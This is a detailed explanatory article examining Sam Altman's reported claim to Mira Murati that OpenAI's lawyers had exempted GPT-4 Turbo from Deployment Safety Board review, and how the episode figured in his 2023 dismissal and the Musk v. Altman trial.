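# Altman's reported claim that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review

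## OpenAI's safety review in 2023 and the people involved

OpenAI had an internal group, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), that reviewed its models before release. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the DSB. Murati has since testified under oath that the statement was untrue, as Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

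OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of language models, which produce text in response to written instructions. On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman. He returned five days later after pressure from employees and investors. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had already sent three of his fellow directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, which included the exchange with Murati. The exchange came up again in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, which went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Its value as evidence depends partly on what the DSB was and which models it had to review.

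### The Deployment Safety Board

In October 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft each described their joint DSB in papers for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and ran the supercomputers on which OpenAI developed its largest models. Microsoft dated the DSB's processes to 2021 and explained that the companies had expected to need a thorough review of safety and alignment (whether a system pursues the ends its makers intend) before any law required one. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold".

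Under that wording, the DSB could delay a release by either company. OpenAI noted that the DSB dealt with deployment, not with earlier decisions such as whether to train a model of a given size.

Staff of the two companies prepared what Microsoft called "artefacts" for each review. These were records of how the developers had looked for, measured and reduced risks, with results from adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and from outside evaluators "as appropriate". The reviewers also considered what the model could do, which developers of large models often learn only by experiment. Microsoft then ran a separate review of each product it built with a model. OpenAI described monitoring after release, but not a second review before release.

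OpenAI's account of its work on GPT-4 shows some of the evidence available before a release. Outside testers judged that access to GPT-4 alone would not be enough for someone to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, though in some cases it cut research time by several hours. Security specialists found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at writing code to exploit them. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group with early access, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and early versions failed. OpenAI did not say which of these results went to the DSB, but they are the kind of material Microsoft listed.

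Neither company named the DSB's members or explained how they reached a decision, what happened if OpenAI's and Microsoft's members disagreed, or whether a chief executive could overrule them.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, testified in a video deposition shown to the jury in *Musk v. Altman*. According to the live notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, she compared making AI models to alchemy, since nobody has a clear-cut way to test them for safety, and said that the methods of OpenAI's safety board, the DSB, had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The notes quote only those three words of her assessment and give no dates, so they don't show how careful the DSB was by the autumn of 2023. They do suggest that its procedures were still changing, as does OpenAI's paper, in which the company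 wrote that it had learned from the review of GPT-4 and that the DSB's role might evolve.

Keach Hagey, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who published an account of the exchange in 2025, writes of a "joint safety board" with Microsoft. This is almost certainly the DSB, which OpenAI itself called joint. Two accounts of what appears to be the same release also support this reading. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the dismissal, says Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of a "joint safety committee". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, told the court that the DSB had not yet evaluated the model.

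### Which releases needed review

Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had together defined "capability thresholds", and that a model which crossed one would trigger a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". But neither company published the thresholds, said how it measured capability, or explained what happened when OpenAI changed a model that the DSB had already approved. GPT-4 Turbo may have been such a case, so it is unclear whether the rule required a review of it.

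OpenAI's paper called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment", while Microsoft's reported that the DSB had already reviewed "several frontier models, including GPT-4". GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so both statements can be true if the DSB reviewed other models between then and October. Some of those may have been variants of GPT-4. Microsoft may also have counted earlier reviews that OpenAI did not consider subject to the threshold.

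Earlier disputes provide better evidence on whether variants of GPT-4 needed review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Whatever Altman knew at the time, this account makes sense only if individual changes to GPT-4 needed separate approval.

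### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 at DevDay, its developer conference. This was eleven days after it had published its description of the DSB and eleven days before the directors dismissed Altman. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) described the model as "the next generation" of GPT-4 and "more capable".

GPT-4 Turbo differed from existing versions of GPT-4 most visibly in price and in how much text it could take in at once. This limit, called the context window, was 128,000 tokens (word fragments), or more than 300 pages, compared with 8,000 or 32,000 tokens for the existing versions. Its training data covered world events up to April 2023. Developers paid one cent per thousand tokens of input and three cents per thousand tokens of output, compared with three and six cents for the 8,000-token version of GPT-4. OpenAI also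 reported that the new model was better at tasks that required following instructions closely, such as always answering in a fixed data format. It could call several outside software functions in response to one message, and a companion version accepted images.

OpenAI released the model as a preview that every paying developer could use from the first day, and promised a stable version within weeks. OpenAI did not mention the DSB, or any other safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, in the announcement.

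Peters's report of Murati's testimony refers only to a "new AI model". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits the *New Yorker* with identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's attorney, Sarah Eddy, also used that name when she questioned Sutskever about the matter in October 2025, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. No one appears to dispute the identification.

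### Passing a review and falling outside it

Altman reportedly told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review. No account describes him telling her that it had passed one.

When the DSB approves a model, its members have looked at the test results and judged the risk acceptable. Someone can decide that the rule does not cover a model by considering the rule's wording and purpose, without knowing much about the model. A model exempted this way may be quite safe, but no one on the DSB has judged it to be, and its developers may never have assembled the evidence that a review would require.

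Deciding whether a rule covers a particular case is ordinary legal work, especially when two companies share the rule and one might object if the other ignored it. OpenAI's legal department had no special competence, however, to say whether GPT-4 Turbo would help a malware author. An executive who hears that the lawyers have cleared something also has a reason to stop asking, which she might not have if the chief executive merely said he would rather skip the review. But a claim about what the lawyers said is easy to check. Murati went to Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's.

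Even a sincere legal opinion might not have settled whether the DSB had to review GPT-4 Turbo. In their 2023 papers, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gave the legal department authority over what the DSB reviewed, and neither said who had that authority.

The published wording suggests that GPT-4 Turbo needed review. The trigger was capability, GPT-4 had met it, and OpenAI was telling customers that GPT-4 Turbo was more capable than GPT-4. Exempting it would have required a further rule about successors to approved models, and if OpenAI and Microsoft had one, they did not publish it. But "more capable" is also the language of a product launch, so the phrase does not show where the model stood against a threshold that outsiders have never seen. There was also a respectable case for an exemption. The model descended from GPT-4, which the DSB had reviewed within the past year or so, and much of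 what OpenAI advertised was lower cost and greater convenience. If the threshold was meant to catch large jumps in ability, a cheaper version of an approved model might reasonably have been exempt.

Two witnesses at the trial were more concerned with the principle of safety review than with the particular model. Campbell accepted that the version of GPT-4 released in India posed no great risk, but argued that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, put it more bluntly, according to TechCrunch: "if something needs to be subject to safety review, it needs to happen". His argument depends on GPT-4 Turbo having needed review, which was the open question. Campbell's also applies when the need for review is unclear, because skipping review in those cases sets a precedent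 too.

### The executives and the directors

Altman ran the company and sat on its board. Murati, as chief technology officer, was responsible for getting models ready for release. Kwon had joined in 2021 as general counsel, the head of its legal department, and later became chief strategy officer. Which title he held at the time of the exchange is in dispute. Sutskever was a co-founder and chief scientist.

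The three directors from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Toner, who worked on strategy at a research centre on security and technology; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. The sixth director was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the meetings.

The six were directors of a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, an unusual legal position for a technology company. In *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate*, Altman told senators in May 2023 that the subsidiary was subject to the nonprofit's mission, that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity and not OpenAI's investors, and that independent directors held no shares. The directors could dismiss the chief executive. Under the bylaws, a majority could also remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. By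 November 2023, after several resignations, three of the six were outside directors. They could not act against Altman unless one of the three insiders joined them, and Sutskever did.

The directors had much less power to find things out. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft described them as having a seat on the DSB, receiving copies of its decisions or having a say in what it reviewed. To learn whether a model had gone through the DSB, a director had to ask management, usually Altman or someone who reported to him. In December 2023, after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI published a new framework for catastrophic risks under which the chief executive would make day-to-day decisions and the company would keep the directors informed, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

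McCauley told the court that the directors' job was to oversee the for-profit company, and that they had lost confidence in the information they had to rely on to make decisions. Toner had said much the same in a 2024 podcast interview. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the directors, in some cases lied to them outright, and given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she learned about on Twitter. In her deposition, she said this had not surprised her because she was used to the directors knowing little.

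Toner and McCauley both voted to remove Altman, so they have an interest in showing that they had cause. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the vote, supports their account of at least the ChatGPT launch. Robertson and colleagues noted her testimony that the directors had all voiced "extreme concern" about a launch that nobody had told them about. Zilis is not a neutral witness either, because Musk's lawyers represented her at the trial.

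Sutskever worked at OpenAI, was a director, and wrote the memo that accused Altman of lying about the DSB. But when Eddy asked him in 2025 whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, even he said he did not know.

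## What Altman reportedly said and what Kwon answered

Murati testified that Altman and Kwon told her different things, and that she then made sure the model went through the DSB. Other accounts differ from hers on several details, including how firmly Kwon contradicted Altman.

### The order of events

Altman apparently made his claim about the legal department in writing. Hagey described the claim in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 March 2025, and two summaries of her article trace it to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* refers to a screenshot "purportedly from Murati's Slack channel". Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* adds that Murati later shared the screenshot with the directors.

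Tasha McCauley confirmed under oath that the directors had seen such screenshots. Heath (2026) published part of her deposition in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, after the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January. A lawyer asked her whether one of the incidents behind the dismissal was Altman's "misrepresentation" that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need review. She said yes and added that "we saw screenshots to that effect". The lawyer supplied the word "misrepresentation", and McCauley's own words concern what Altman wrote, not what Kwon had told him.

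Peters writes that Murati went to Kwon "after speaking with Altman", which may refer to a conversation or, loosely, to Slack messages. If they did talk, the screenshots might show a later message that referred to the conversation. Peters, Heath and the two summaries of Hagey's article don't quote the message. Its wording matters because "legal said we don't need the DSB" would be a much stronger claim than "I think legal is fine with this".

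None of these writers gives a date for the exchange either. It must have happened before Sutskever sent his memo, and it probably happened before the launch on 6 November 2023, since the DSB reviewed models before release.

Murati then checked with Kwon. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #12*, the head lawyer denied saying what Altman had attributed to him. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI companies, had argued since the dismissal that Altman deserved it. Windows Central writes that the lead counsel "refuted the allegations", which could suggest that Kwon was responding to the newspaper, but Al-Sibai makes clear that he was answering Murati.

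It would help to know what Murati asked Kwon. If she asked whether he had told Altman that GPT-4 Turbo could skip the DSB, a "no" would directly contradict Altman. If she asked whether the model had to go through the DSB, Kwon's answer could have differed from Altman's without denying that the two had discussed it.

Whatever he said did not reassure her. She told the court that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

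### What the accounts rest on

Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai. Her article was an excerpt from *The Optimist*, her book about Altman, so the two count as one account. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to her for the article. Mowshowitz guessed from the article's content and timing that Murati was a key source, though he said he had no private knowledge of this.

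If he is right, most of the public evidence about the exchange comes from Murati. Sutskever learned of it from her and used her screenshots in that part of his memo. McCauley knew of it from screenshots, which Al-Sibai also traces to Murati. These accounts therefore corroborate one another less than independent accounts would. The screenshots are an exception because they would show what Altman wrote at the time, regardless of anyone's later memory.

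Murati is still the best witness to the exchange apart from Altman and Kwon, because she dealt with both men and testified under oath. But she gave her deposition in 2025, about two years after the event, when she was running a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. She had also been unhappy with Altman for some time. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints about his management that she wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to him. According to Fortune (2025), Karen Hao wrote in the *Atlantic* that Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do).

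Yet Murati seems unlikely to have invented the story to get rid of Altman. She testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Field notes that she was the first to sign the letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave after the dismissal. Field also thinks the documents shown at the trial "mostly confuse her own story". They do make her position during the dismissal hard to follow, but that has little bearing on whether she remembered Kwon's answer correctly.

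### Where the accounts differ

| Account | What needed no review | Who had supposedly said so | Kwon's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagey, summarised by Mowshowitz | GPT-4 Turbo | The legal department | He had not said that |
| Hagey, summarised by Windows Central | GPT-4 Turbo | The legal team | He "refuted the allegations" |
| Hagey, summarised by Al-Sibai | "A specific ChatGPT product" | One lawyer | He had never said it |
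| Murati's testimony, reported by Peters | "A new AI model" | The legal department | "Not the same thing" as Altman's account |
| McCauley's testimony, published by Heath | GPT-4 Turbo | The legal department | Not mentioned |

The unnamed model in Peters's report was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's testimony matches Hagey's account so closely that if she meant another model, almost the same thing must have happened twice.

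The supposed exemption also seems to have covered the whole model. It is easily confused with the directors' separate complaint about three enhancements to GPT-4 that *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes as "somewhat controversial". McCauley answered separate questions about the two incidents. In the earlier one, Altman said that the reviewers had approved the enhancements, and in the later one, that GPT-4 Turbo did not need their review.

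It is harder to tell whether Altman cited the legal department or Kwon in particular. Most accounts refer to the department, but Al-Sibai refers to one lawyer, and Sutskever gave this part of his memo the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Kwon's denial directly contradicts Altman if Altman named him, but if Altman named only the department, another lawyer might have given the advice without Kwon's knowledge. That seems unlikely for a formal decision about a rule that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, since Kwon, as the senior lawyer, would normally have heard of it. But a colleague could easily have made an informal remark that never reached him.

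It is unclear whether Kwon was still general counsel at the time. Writers summarising Hagey call him the head lawyer or lead counsel, but Peters does not say when he moved from general counsel to chief strategy officer. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon had been general counsel then, and Sutskever said he did not remember. If Kwon had already moved, he was a less reliable source on what the legal department had advised, though he would still have known what he himself had told Altman.

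The most important difference between the accounts is in Kwon's answer. In Hagey's account, Kwon denied having said what Altman claimed. Murati's testimony, as Peters quotes it, is milder. She said there was "misalignment" between the two men and that what they were saying was "not the same thing". A flat denial would fit this, but so would an answer such as "I said it might not need review, and that we should check". Hagey may have had better information about Kwon's words, or she or her summarisers may have made his answer sound firmer than it was. Murati's version deserves more weight because she heard the answer herself and was under oath.

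### Whether the DSB reviewed the model

Murati says she had the DSB review GPT-4 Turbo, but some reports could suggest that OpenAI released it without a review. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, writes that Altman told Murati the legal team had cleared a model to "bypass" the DSB, but does not mention the review that followed. Mowshowitz, who wrote before Murati's testimony became public, refers to "the decision not to go through the safety board". If Murati is right, either nobody made that decision or she reversed it.

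The evidence that the review took place is her statement, which Peters paraphrases. Her job was to get models ready for release, so she should have known whether it did. Peters does not report when the DSB considered the model, what it concluded, or whether it finished before the launch on 6 November.

The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo does not show that one was required. Murati acted "to be safe", and she may have done so because she thought the rules demanded a review, or because she had heard two conflicting answers and did not want to rely on either. The published rules don't settle whether a review was required, so Altman could have been right that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt but wrong that the lawyers had said so.

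### A lie, a misunderstanding or a loose paraphrase

In her best-known answer, Murati said "No" when a lawyer asked whether, "as you understand it", Altman had been telling the truth when he made the statement. Her answer rested on comparing what Altman and Kwon told her, and Peters does not report that she was present when Kwon gave Altman any advice. Her "No" is therefore weak evidence of what Kwon had said to Altman, and weaker evidence of what Altman believed. He could have believed the statement even if it was untrue, but the headline material on Peters's article presents her answer as testimony that he lied to her.

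There is a reasonable case that Altman lied. He had a motive, since a review could delay a launch, and the lawyers' authority would discourage Murati from insisting on one. Hagey's version of Kwon's answer and the rest of Murati's testimony also support this. Khaleej Times quotes her complaining of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". When lawyers asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied "Not always", according to Harrison Dupré. Altman's earlier statement about the three enhancements makes a lie somewhat more likely, because it also overstated what the safety process had cleared. It does not prove much by itself, since it is equally unclear what he knew then.

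Lying would have been foolish because Murati could check with Kwon, as she did, but that doesn't rule it out. She accused Altman of telling different things to colleagues who talk to each other, which always carries the risk of being found out.

A misunderstanding is also plausible. Kwon might have said that a cheaper successor to GPT-4 could fall below the threshold, and Altman might have heard that it did. When questioning Sutskever, Eddy assumed that Kwon and Altman had discussed the matter. A lawyer's question is not evidence that they had, but if they had, Altman could have misunderstood Kwon. Murati's complaints from 2022 also fit this reading. Field reports that she urged Altman to "get informed", to use official channels when he wanted changes, and to come directly to her when he was unsure how things were going. This suggests a chief executive who acted on partial information and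 could easily get a legal opinion wrong.

Or Altman might have understood a cautious remark correctly and passed it on as the legal department's decision. People often do this, usually to end an argument, and many would not call it lying. It would still have misled Murati about whether a lawyer had considered the question and answered it, which is what she needed to know. If Altman knew he was overstating the advice, this is much closer to a lie than to a misunderstanding.

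Murati's wording fits all three explanations. A flat denial from Kwon would make a misunderstanding less likely, though people also deny having said things when they think someone has distorted them. Altman's statement was probably untrue as he put it, but the evidence is too thin to say with confidence whether he knew that. Altman's exact message and Kwon's own account of what he had told Altman before Murati asked would both help.

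Mowshowitz reaches a firmer conclusion, that leaving GPT-4 Turbo out of the safety review was "not crazy" but lying about the lawyer's opinion was "highly unacceptable". He is right to separate the two, because Altman could have argued openly that a successor to an approved model did not need another review, and Murati could have judged that argument on its merits. But Mowshowitz's criticism assumes that Altman knew what Kwon thought and misreported it. If Altman had misunderstood Kwon, then passing on a legal opinion about a safety review without making sure he had it right would be careless, and fairly serious in a chief executive, but not dishonest.

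## How the exchange became part of the case for removing Altman

Sutskever's memo to the three outside directors cited Murati's dispute with Altman over what the lawyers had said as one of many examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty.

### From the screenshots to the memo

Sutskever had wanted Altman gone well before he wrote the memo. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his testimony on 1 October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The exchange about GPT-4 Turbo almost certainly came too late to have turned him against Altman. Mowshowitz, summarising Hagey, traces Sutskever's change of mind to a dispute over who would run research, a job Altman had promised to both Sutskever and his colleague Jakub Pachocki.

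Robertson and colleagues noted Toner's testimony that the dismissal began when Sutskever asked for a conversation and raised serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever then had further discussions with the outside directors, and at least one of them asked whether he had screenshots. He could not remember when. He thought it was "most likely" D'Angelo who asked, but soon added that all three might have asked together.

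Sutskever had already told the directors that he thought Altman lied, so they asked him for evidence. Most or all of the screenshots he gave them came from Murati. He said he had used them to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". That is a reasonable way to show a habit, but it works less well when most of the evidence comes from one person.

Sutskever seems to have described a longer effort at the trial. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the directors. He may have started before anyone asked him to, or the report may combine the year he spent thinking about removing Altman with the time he spent on the memo.

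A longer version of the Reuters story adds that Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". This seems to conflict with Murati's testimony that she had wanted Altman to stay. She may have listened to Sutskever without agreeing, or changed her mind once she saw what the dismissal was doing to the company. Still, it is a reason to be more cautious about her motives for handing over the screenshots.

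On the first page of the memo, which lawyers later marked Exhibit 19, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. The section on GPT-4 Turbo, "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", was on about the fourth page, judging by the page numbers the lawyers read out. Later sections had headings such as "Pitting People Against Each Other" and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Sutskever was therefore using the exchange mainly as an example of lying, which he could do without knowing whether the DSB had reviewed the model.

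He sent the memo to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the directors a similar memo about Brockman. He thought the right response to Altman's conduct was to fire him.

On 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field. They announced the decision the next day.

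### What Sutskever knew first-hand

Late in the deposition, Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, questioned Sutskever about the GPT-4 Turbo section. Sutskever confirmed that all its screenshots had come from Murati and said that he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. Eddy asked whether Kwon had been "disturbed" by his discussions with Altman. Sutskever replied that he had got this from Murati, "and I believed it".

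Sutskever did not know whether the DSB had reviewed the model and was unsure whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He said he had thought he knew at the time but realised in hindsight that he had not.

This last answer considerably weakens Sutskever's accusation. He had assumed that Altman wanted to avoid a review, which would have been the obvious motive for inventing legal advice. If Altman did not mind whether the DSB looked at the model, he had little reason to lie about the lawyers, and a misunderstanding becomes more likely.

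Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He added that secondhand knowledge could be useful but was "an invitation for further investigation". Sutskever acknowledged that he had not been in a position to know, but he did not retract his account or say that Altman had told the truth or that Murati had misled him.

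Sutskever was just as trusting of Murati elsewhere in the memo. He wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm, for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and told Sutskever, who did not check with Lightcap. She also told him that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe, and he did not ask Brockman about it. When Eddy asked why not, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him.

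Sutskever knew some of what was in the memo from his own dealings with Altman. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. But his account of the GPT-4 Turbo exchange was secondhand.

His testimony does not weaken the screenshots or Murati's later account under oath, since neither depends on what he knew. But the heading in his memo was a claim about Kwon's opinion as well as about what Altman had told Murati. To know that Altman's message was false, the directors needed either a message from Kwon or Murati's account of what Kwon had told her. McCauley testified that they saw screenshots, but that does not establish which of the two they had.

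Sutskever had mixed incentives when he testified. Heath reports that Sutskever's vested OpenAI shares were worth $4 billion in November 2023. He still had a financial interest in the company in 2025, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But he had left to start another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. The shares gave him a reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI, but when asked about GPT-4 Turbo he mostly admitted that he had been careless, which makes his answers easier to believe.

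In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to several people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether the directors had done so, and he did not recall discussing any follow-up with them. He called the process that led to the removal "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

The directors spoke to Murati, and Field reports Toner's testimony that these conversations were "a significant factor" in their decision to remove Altman. They therefore had a chance to question someone who had dealt with both Altman and Kwon. None of the directors' published testimony describes a conversation with Kwon. Asking him might have settled the matter quickly, but he worked for Altman, who might have found out they were asking.

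### Two other disputes about the DSB

OpenAI's directors had more reason than most boards to care what their chief executive told a colleague about a lawyer's opinion, because they had already received bad information about the DSB, or none at all.

Altman told the directors themselves that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had reportedly approved only one. Because his statement was about approvals he said had already happened, they could compare it with what the DSB had actually done.

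In the India incident, TechCrunch reports that Microsoft released the unreviewed model through its Bing search engine, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says that Altman did not tell the directors. Mowshowitz goes further and writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. If so, Altman also shared responsibility for breaking the rule. The claim that he did not tell the directors has better support, because McCauley confirmed under oath that his failure to disclose the test was one of the incidents behind the dismissal.

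| Incident | What Altman reportedly said or left out | Whom he told | Who lacked the correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 enhancements | He said the DSB had approved all three | The directors | The directors, until Toner learned that it had approved one |
| GPT-4 test in India | He did not mention that Microsoft had gone ahead without approval | No one among the outside directors, by these accounts | The outside directors |
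| GPT-4 Turbo | He said the legal department had decided that it needed no review | Murati | Murati, until she checked with Kwon |

The exchange mattered to the directors because they depended on executives such as Murati for information about the DSB. If she had believed Altman and a director had then asked her about GPT-4 Turbo, she could have repeated his claim in good faith. Her answer would have looked like confirmation from a second executive, even though the information came only from Altman.

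Yet the exchange probably did the least harm of the three incidents. Murati says she had the DSB review GPT-4 Turbo, whereas Microsoft released a model in India without approval and the directors heard a false account of the enhancements.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit governance, about a more serious version of the claim. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that directors could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right on those assumptions, but Murati's testimony contradicts the first one. If Altman made a false claim that she caught in time, the directors still had good reason to ask him about it, but it would be a weak reason to dismiss him.

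### The other grounds for removal

The directors had better evidence for some of their other complaints, the strongest of which concerned McCauley and Toner. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, Altman then falsely told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.

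Sutskever would have heard Altman's claim himself, and McCauley knew what she had said. Both took part in the decision to remove Altman, so the directors did not need an intermediary's account. The alleged lie also concerned who would sit on the board that supervised Altman. Mowshowitz thinks it was enough on its own to justify the dismissal. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner as saying that the alleged lie damaged the directors' trust when they were "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to fire him.

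The discontent with Toner was real, though. Sutskever testified that he had thought her article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported removing her or asking her to leave.

This accusation closely resembles the one about GPT-4 Turbo. In both, Altman allegedly attributed a convenient opinion to an absent colleague, McCauley in one case and Kwon or his department in the other. Directors who were sure that he had misquoted McCauley would have found it easier to believe that he had misquoted Kwon. That inference is reasonable up to a point, but it means that the McCauley incident supported the accusation about GPT-4 Turbo more than that accusation supported it.

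Toner testified about an earlier attempt to change the board's membership. In April 2023, she said, Altman emailed the directors to suggest that D'Angelo step down, saying that his company's product, Poe, which used language models from OpenAI and its competitors, created a conflict of interest. The directors had already agreed that the unacceptable conflict was close involvement with a company training its own advanced models, and D'Angelo's company was not training any. Toner thought that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had become a more active director. She also said that Altman had stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board and had generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead.

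The financial complaint was that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in other companies, and had not told the directors. According to Toner, D'Angelo began asking about the fund after other guests at a dinner questioned its structure. Altman said he did not benefit from it and, by Mowshowitz's account, that his ownership was temporary and for tax reasons. Toner's objection applied even if that was true, because Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. His ownership of the fund was also much easier to prove than what was said in a conversation.

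Altman also failed to tell the directors about the launch of ChatGPT. Toner testified that this made her think he was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". This incident can be judged without knowing what he believed or what someone else had told him, because the directors had not known about the launch.

The exchange was supporting evidence, less important than these complaints. Screenshots of it gave the directors an apparent example of Altman misleading an executive about safety procedures, but they had stronger evidence that he had misled or failed to inform the board. They would very likely have removed him without the exchange.

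### The reasons the directors gave

McCauley has linked the exchange to the dismissal most directly. In her deposition, she agreed that it and five other incidents had each played a part. Because a lawyer chose the incidents, her answers are good evidence that the exchange contributed to the dismissal but weak evidence of how much.

She was more general in her own words. Piedmont Exedra reported her testimony that the directors had "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior leaders. The exchange could belong under either of the last two.

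Toner has not singled out the exchange in her published remarks. Robertson and colleagues noted her testimony that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not on any one incident. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) describes her account as one of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. Her 2024 complaint about inaccurate information on safety processes concerned what Altman had told the directors, so it fits the three enhancements better than it fits his remark to Murati.

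Sutskever included the exchange in a memo he intended to support Altman's termination. He clearly thought at the time that it counted against Altman, whatever he later thought of his evidence.

The directors' public statement was narrower than their private case. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Read literally, this covers his statement about the enhancements, his silence about India, ChatGPT and the fund, and his claim about McCauley, which he made to Sutskever, a director. It doesn't cover the exchange, because Altman was communicating with Murati, though the exchange could help explain why the directors no longer trusted him. They repeated the accusation in a second statement that Sunday, saying that Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

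The directors also had a practical reason to leave this conversation out. Mowshowitz writes that they stayed quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their information. Altman would have recognised any description of the conversation and could easily have guessed who had reported it. Mowshowitz objects that this does not explain why the directors kept their reasons from Murati herself. They had apparently told her by the early hours of 20 November. Field reports that she texted Altman then to say they had walked her through "all the reasons".

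## What the inquiry and the trial established

Neither OpenAI's inquiry into the dismissal nor the trial of Musk's lawsuit produced a public finding on whether Altman misrepresented the lawyers' advice. OpenAI published only a summary of the inquiry, and the jury decided the case without having to judge Altman's honesty.

### The WilmerHale review

When Altman returned in November 2023, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. In messages to employees, Altman and Taylor announced that Murati would again be chief technology officer and that the new directors would oversee an independent review. Altman also listed "Jason", presumably Kwon, among the company's leaders. Murati and Kwon, the two people who could best check Altman's account, were therefore still at OpenAI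 when the review began.

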